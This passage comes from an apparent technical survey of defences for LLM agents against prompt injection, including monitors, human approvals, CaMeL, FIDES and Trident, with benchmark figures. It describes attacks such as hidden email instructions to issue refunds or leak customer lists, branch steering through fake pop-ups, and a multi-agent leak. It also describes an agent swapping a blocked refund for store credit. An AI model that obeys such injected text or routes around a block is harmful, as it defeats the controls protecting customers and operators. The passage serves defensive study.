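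**Substituting** a permitted call means the harness makes the correction instead of the model. Sankar and colleagues wrote a program that searches for nearby arguments and proves that the rules allow the new call. It found a correction for 88 of the 252 calls with wrong arguments, typically in two milliseconds. In 64 of those 88, the correction was to send the refund to the original payment method. The search ran on recorded calls, so nobody knows how agents or customers would have reacted. A customer who asked for a gift card may not want the money back on a credit card, so the agent should ask before the harness changes the call.

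An agent **replans** after most refusals anyway, and this takes time. On tasks that required a booking change, Kang and colleagues' verifier added 1.7 to 3.8 turns to the average conversation, while the guard with fixed messages added 3.9 to 5.8. Each failed plan also uses some of the shop agent's 15 steps, so the harness should limit blocked calls and switch to its fallback code before the steps run out.

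### Handing the decision to a person

In Claude Code's automatic mode, a classifier decides whether each action may run. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user to approve actions.

Asking users for permission is only useful if they read what they approve. Anthropic found that users accept 97% of Claude Code's permission requests. Most requests are probably harmless, so that rate alone doesn't prove carelessness. The company therefore also ran an experiment with 1,053 paid testers, replacing the text of one permission request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it, while the classifier blocked 89% of the same commands. Testers also seemed to pay less attention with practice, refusing about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more requests.

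Anthropic published these results to justify making automatic mode its default. The testers also worked in a test environment and might have been more careful with their own code. The classifier's 89% applies only to obvious dangers, not to hidden ones like those in Wu and colleagues' tests. Still, a 13.6% refusal rate for clearly dangerous commands is too low for a shop to rely on approvals that staff click through by the dozen.

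People may pay more attention to decisions that are rarer and more substantial. Claude Code's users reject 39% of the plans it shows them, compared with 3% of individual permission requests. This suggests that the shop should ask staff about a whole case instead of every step, although users may just have more to disagree with in a plan. The shop could also measure staff's attention as Anthropic did, by occasionally adding a fake refund request that they should refuse.

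If nobody is there to approve an action, the harness has to refuse it or wait. According to Anthropic's documentation page *permission modes*, Claude Code running unattended in manual mode denies any call that needs approval unless the user has allowed it in advance. If a shop's staff must approve refunds and they go home at six, a request that arrives at seven has to wait until morning, and the agent should tell the customer so.

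### Preventing violations and completing tasks

The monitor's guarantee for R1 holds however well the agent recovers from a block. But it covers only the actions named in the rule, and a blocked agent may try others. Suppose the shop adds a tool that gives customers store credit. An agent that can't issue a refund might offer $50 of credit instead, and R1 would allow it. The shop should therefore write the rule to cover every tool that can give a customer something of value.

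No monitor can guarantee that the agent completes its task. Sometimes the limits make completion impossible, as they did for seven of the 89 tasks in Davidovich and colleagues' tests. The loss was greater when Sankar and colleagues let agents read data but not change it on DTap, a benchmark of attacks on agents. The success rate of direct attacks fell from 57.9% to 5.9%, but the agents' success rate on ordinary tasks also fell, from 53.1% to 12.5%. In the telecom part of the benchmark, where ordinary tasks rarely require changes to data, the agents completed about 75% of those tasks with or without the monitor.

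## Fixing the plan before the agent reads untrusted data

A monitor lets the model choose its next step even when the model has just read a fraudster's email. Developers can instead have the model write a plan before it reads any untrusted text. They can then check the plan much as they would check a conventional program, and the harness can enforce it during the run.

### Control-flow integrity

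Security engineers developed a similar defence for compiled software. An attacker who exploits a flaw such as a buffer overflow can make a program jump to a function that its developers never meant it to call at that point. In *Control-Flow Integrity*, Abadi, Budiu and colleagues (2005) prevent this by computing the program's control-flow graph in advance and restricting execution to it.

Most jumps in a program have a fixed destination, so a tool can check them before the program runs. The rest need a check during the run. In one example, a sorting function receives the address of either a "less than" or a "greater than" comparison function. The tool puts the same label at the start of both comparison functions, and the sorting function may jump only to code with that label. This works even against an attacker who can change all of the program's data at any time.

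Such an attacker can still swap one permitted destination for another. For example, replacing "less than" with "greater than" passes the check and reverses the order of the list. Abadi and colleagues acknowledge that attacks within the permitted graph still succeed, and agents with fixed plans have the same weakness.

### Plans and programs

The simplest version for agents is called plan-then-execute. In *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025) give the example of a user who asks an assistant to send today's schedule to their boss. Before opening the calendar, the model commits to one call to read it and another to email the boss. An instruction hidden in a calendar entry can't add a call or change the recipient, but it can change the email's contents.

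A fixed list of calls cannot express a choice, such as paying a refund only if staff approve it. A program can. In CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues at Google DeepMind introduced in 2025, a model writes a new program for each request. Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLoT*, describe its components:

- The planner is a language model that reads the user's request and writes a program in a restricted form of Python. It never sees what the tools return.
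- The quarantined model reads untrusted text and extracts facts from it. It has no tools and cannot change the program.
- The interpreter is ordinary code that runs the program. For every value, it records where the value came from and who may read it. Before each tool call, it uses these records to check the developers' rules.

### The support agent as a program

CaMeL assumes that the user is honest, but the shop's customers may not be. The planner therefore must not read their emails, and its only input should be an instruction from the shop, such as "Answer the next message, and refund the order if staff approve." It might write this program:

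```
message = read_inbox()
request = ask_quarantined("Find the order number and kind of request.",
                          message, Request)  # "refund" or "question"
order = lookup_order(request.order_id)
if request.kind == "refund":
    if request_approval(order.id) == "granted":
        issue_refund(order.id)
        reply = "Your refund is on its way."
    else:
        reply = "We cannot refund this order."
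else:
    reply = ask_quarantined("Answer the question from this record.",
                            [message, order], Text)
send_email(order.customer_email, reply)
```

Suppose a message contains a hidden instruction to refund order 118 and email the customer list to a stranger. The instruction may completely control the quarantined model's output, but no path in the program emails a stranger. As for the refund, the attacker can at most make the program request staff approval for it.

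The shop's instruction is the same for every customer, so the planner needs to write this program only once, and staff can review it before the agent uses it. The agent then becomes a routing workflow, in which a model picks among branches that staff have already reviewed.

A checker can also examine the program before any tool runs, so rejecting a program leaves nothing to undo. Nikolaou and colleagues' system, CaMeLoT, turns each of CaMeL's programs into a finite model and searches the model for violations of temporal-logic rules, much as graph checks do for declared workflows. If it finds a violation, it sends the planner the path that breaks the rule and requests a new program.

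For the shop's three rules, the work divides as follows:

| Rule | What a checker can establish from the program | What depends on the run |
|---|---|---|
| R1: no refund without approval | The refund is in the "granted" branch and uses the same order number as the approval | Whether the decision really came from staff |
| R2: no outside email after reading records | The address comes from the order record, never from the message | Whether the order belongs to the customer who wrote |
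| R3: every request gets an answer | Every path ends with an email | Whether staff decide and every call succeeds |

R3 benefits the most. A monitor can't enforce it by blocking calls, but a checker can confirm that every path through a short program includes a reply. R2 still needs a check during the run, because a fraudster might quote someone else's order number. The program would then email that order's owner, whose address counts as outside. If the interpreter denies the email, CaMeL ends the run and the customer gets no answer, so the shop would need a fallback for R3.

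Nikolaou and colleagues found that they could check 22 of CaMeL's 28 rules for AgentDojo in advance. The other six depend on facts known only during the run, such as who has access to a shared file. In a second test, CaMeLoT rejected all seven unsafe plans for an agent that responds to security alerts, while a simplified CaMeL rejected one. The researchers deliberately chose rules that CaMeL cannot express naturally, so the test shows what CaMeLoT adds but is not a fair comparison of the two systems.

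One of their rules has the same weakness as *Agentproof*'s check for a human step. The rule requires the agent to request approval before it disconnects a computer from the network, but a plan that disconnects the computer whatever the answer still complies.

Python makes such checks harder. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) recommends replacing it with a language designed for security, because features such as exceptions make a program's possible paths hard to analyse.

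### What the guarantee covers

Let u be the trusted input and d the untrusted data that the agent reads during the run. Then

plan = planner(u)

∀d: trace(plan, d) ∈ paths(plan)

The planner finishes before the untrusted data d arrives, so d cannot change which steps the plan contains. It can still change the values those steps use, which of the plan's branches the program takes, and how many times a loop repeats. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) defines the guarantee in the same way.

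In what researchers call branch steering, an attacker exploits the agent's choice between branches of its plan. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) demonstrates the attack on agents that operate a computer by looking at the screen and clicking. The agents' plans include a routine for closing cookie pop-ups. When the researchers put a fake pop-up inside an advertisement, the agent clicked it and went to the attacker's website, even though every step it took was in the plan. Comparing the screenshot with the page's code stopped only some versions of the attack, and asking a second model to check the click was also unreliable.

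An attacker can also change the values the program uses. In the shop's program, the quarantined model writes the answers to questions, so a hidden instruction could make it promise a refund. CaMeL's rules can limit where that text goes, but they can't ensure that it is true. *Securing LLM Agents Need Intent-to-Execution Integrity* (2026) points out that misleading content can distort a model's judgement even without giving it an instruction.

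The planner's inputs need protection too. If the planner reads a tool description from an outside server, whoever runs that server can influence the plan. *SPA* (2026) describes a system called ACE that avoids this by planning with imaginary tools derived from the user's request alone. ACE matches these to installed tools only after the plan is complete.

The guarantee can also fail when agents work together. Peters-Gill and colleagues asked three agents, each protected by CaMeL, to send a summary of job applicants to a coworker on Slack. They hid an instruction in the applicant database. The first two agents kept to their plans, but the coordinating agent pasted the summary into its request to the third agent. That agent's planner treated the whole request as trusted and added a step that emailed the applicants' details to an attacker. The researchers propose sending instructions and data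 separately and having the interpreter reject any instruction that contains a tool's output. With this change, no attack in their benchmark succeeded.

### The cost in completed tasks

*Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) summarises CaMeL's original results as stopping nearly all the attacks in AgentDojo with comparable task performance. Later tests found a much higher cost. For *Trident* (2026), which introduces a competing system, researchers ran CaMeL on AgentDojo with two models:

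| Model | Defence | Tasks completed, no attack | Successful attacks | Cost per run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | None | 82.5% | 34.1% | $0.012 |
| GPT-4.1 | CaMeL | 42.3% | 0% | $0.034 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | None | 86.6% | 0% | $0.053 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | CaMeL | 46.4% | 0% | $0.076 |

Nikolaou and colleagues got a similar result with Claude Haiku 4.5, which completed 49 of the 97 tasks under CaMeL. Some tasks failed because the plan was poor, and others because a rule blocked harmless work.

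Claude Sonnet 4.5 resisted every attack in the benchmark without CaMeL, so on these figures adding CaMeL nearly halved the number of tasks the model completed and made it no more secure. But the benchmark uses a fixed set of attacks, and a real attacker can keep trying new ones. Peters-Gill and colleagues cite a large study in which attackers who did this had some success against every leading model.

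Fixing the plan seems to lower an agent's success rate less as models improve. Peters-Gill and colleagues ran CaMeL without its rules about data, so only the fixed plan could lower the success rate. On a benchmark of industrial maintenance tasks, the rate fell by an average of 21.6 percentage points across five models, but by 13.4 points for the two strongest, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5.

### Labels and how they spread

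Microsoft's FIDES, which Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025) present in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, relies on labels instead of a complete plan. Its planner still chooses one step at a time. Each piece of data has an integrity label, trusted or untrusted, and a confidentiality label that lists who may read it. When the agent derives z from x and y, z receives the join of their labels:

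label(z) = label(x) ⊔ label(y)

The join of two labels keeps the restrictions of both. Anything derived from both trusted and untrusted data is untrusted, and only people who may read both sources may read the result. If Ana and the staff may read the record for order 117, and Ben and the staff may read the record for order 118, only the staff may read a text based on both.

The harness checks two main rules before a tool call. An action with serious consequences may go ahead only if trusted data led to it, and information may go only to people on that information's list of permitted readers. These rules are weaker than a guarantee that secrets do not influence outputs, which no monitor can enforce exactly. They cover copied data but not what an observer can infer from the agent's choices. For example, if the agent asks for a second approval only when a customer has a history of fraud, anyone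 who sees the second request learns about that history.

Labels spread too far because nobody can reliably tell which parts of the input a language model used, so the safe assumption is that it used everything. If an agent reads Ana's and Ben's records and then writes "We are open until six", the label allows only staff to read that sentence. Integrity labels cause more trouble for the shop. The order number comes from a customer's email, so a rule that requires trusted arguments would block every refund, including those staff have approved. The shop would have to treat the number as trusted once staff approve it.

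Costa and colleagues measured this effect on AgentDojo with GPT-4o. When they applied the rules to an ordinary agent, its completion rate fell from 98.8% to 37.5% on banking tasks and from 93.3% to 20.0% on Slack tasks. Once the agent had read one untrusted text, the harness treated all its later decisions as untrusted.

FIDES limits the damage from untrusted results by storing them in variables. The planner can pass a variable to a tool, or have a quarantined model summarise it, without reading its contents. With the rules in force, FIDES completed 52.5% of banking tasks and 47.6% of Slack tasks, and no attack succeeded. On travel tasks, it completed 41%, compared with 73% for the ordinary agent with rules. The rules rarely interfered with travel tasks, where GPT-4o struggled to use the variables.

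### When the next step depends on the text

The main objection to fixed plans is that many useful jobs require an agent to read something before it can know what to do. An agent can't plan how to "take care of what the caterer's email asks for" without opening the email. Only 20 of AgentDojo's 97 tasks are like this, so the benchmark overstates how well systems that plan first work.

*Trident* introduces ReplanInject, a benchmark in which untrusted content determines part of the plan in 43 of the 45 tasks. With GPT-4.1, CaMeL completed the task in only 116 of 1,215 runs. In 574 runs, its rules blocked a call because it depended on untrusted data, even though the call contained nothing from the attacker.

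One reply is that a good planner can anticipate more than people expect. Foerster and colleagues had planners write long programs with fallbacks for whatever might appear on the screen. The programs averaged 41 tool calls and 40 branches, compared with about five tool calls and four branches for AgentDojo. Of 109 tasks that Claude Sonnet 4.5 had solved without isolation, the isolated version solved 31 on the first attempt and 62 in at least one of five attempts. It used 1.88 times as many tokens as an ordinary agent. A version based on FIDES used 29.6 times as many because it sent the planner the full history at every step.

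Another reply is to give the planner a small amount of information from the untrusted text. FIDES can restrict the quarantined model's answers to a fixed format, such as yes or no, and record that format in the label. A yes-or-no answer carries one bit of information, too little to contain an instruction, so a rule can allow the planner to act on it.

### Replanning within a budget

Trident, the system, counts these bits. Its planner may revise the plan after each answer, but an administrator sets a budget of β bits for answers drawn from untrusted text and σ bits for feedback, such as whether a call succeeded. An answer with k possible values costs log₂ k bits. With the trusted inputs, the users' decisions and the models' random choices held fixed, an attacker can produce at most

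2^(β + σ)

different sequences of steps. If the support agent learned only which of four kinds of request it had received (two bits) and whether one call had succeeded (one bit), the attacker could choose among at most eight. The researchers proved this bound for a model of the system in Lean.

In practice the bound is loose. The median run on ReplanInject used 19 to 26 bits for answers and 5 to 10 for feedback, depending on the model. A total budget of 24 bits would allow 16.8 million sequences, and a single bit can be enough to select a harmful action that the rules permit. The researchers set the budgets too high to have any effect in their main tests, so they credit the results to the rules, human review and hiding the text.

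Those rules come from another model that reads only trusted inputs. In the caterer example, it can allow one payment of up to $5,000 to an account in the company's own vendor records. The email can influence which vendor gets paid, but it cannot supply an account number. If the planner proposes a call outside the task's rules, a person has to approve it, but nobody can approve a call that breaks the administrator's overall rules.

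These are the results for attacked runs on ReplanInject, with the figure for GPT-4.1 before that for Claude Sonnet 4.5:

| Defence | Tasks completed | Successful attacks if people approve everything | Approval requests per run |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20.2%, 58.9% | 68.1%, 12.9% | – |
| CaMeL | 9.8%, 8.8% | 0%, 0% | – |
| FIDES without approvals | 5.1%, 3.3% | 0.1%, 0% | – |
| FIDES with approvals | 36.6%, 75.2% | 6.5%, 6.0% | 1.19, 1.46 |
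| Trident | 54.2%, 64.4% | 4.1%, 3.4% | 0.91, 1.18 |

If people rejected every request that showed the attacker's call, no attack succeeded against Trident or FIDES with approvals. Real reviewers would reject some of these requests and approve others. Trident cost $0.10 to $0.24 per run, compared with at most $0.045 for an agent with no defence.

### Counting the approvals

Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy*, argue that the usual comparisons are unfair to these systems. Companies rarely let an undefended agent act alone. They make it ask before every action with serious consequences, and the benchmarks ignore that work. The researchers therefore counted the AgentDojo tasks that agents based on OpenAI's o3-mini completed without any human help:

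| Agent | Completed without human help |
|---|---|
| Asks before every consequential action | 24.3% |
| Asks only when labels show a broken rule | 35.5% |
| FIDES | 50.1% |
| Prudentia | 59.1% |

By this measure, the guarantees give an agent more autonomy, because people no longer need to check actions that the labels already show to be safe.

Prudentia, Kolluri and colleagues' extension of FIDES, tells the planner which rules apply so that the planner can avoid breaking them. It can also ask a person to endorse a whole text as trusted, so an email that lists ten jobs needs one endorsement instead of ten approvals. With o4-mini, Prudentia needed about half as many human decisions as FIDES (19.2 against 36.8 across the benchmark) but completed slightly fewer tasks (73.2% against 75.7%).

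An endorsement is riskier than an approval, because the agent treats a hidden instruction in an endorsed email like the user's own words. Kolluri and colleagues assume that reviewers would stop any harmful action. That assumption is doubtful, because only 13.6% of testers in Anthropic's experiment refused an obviously dangerous command.

Some requests, such as "do what this email says", let the text decide everything the agent does. No rule can reliably separate the user's wishes from an attacker's in such requests, because the user has expressed no other wish. Trident's attack rate on these tasks was 14% to 28% when people approved everything. The shop can avoid giving its support agent such requests by listing the few things customers usually want, having a checked program handle them, and sending everything else to staff.
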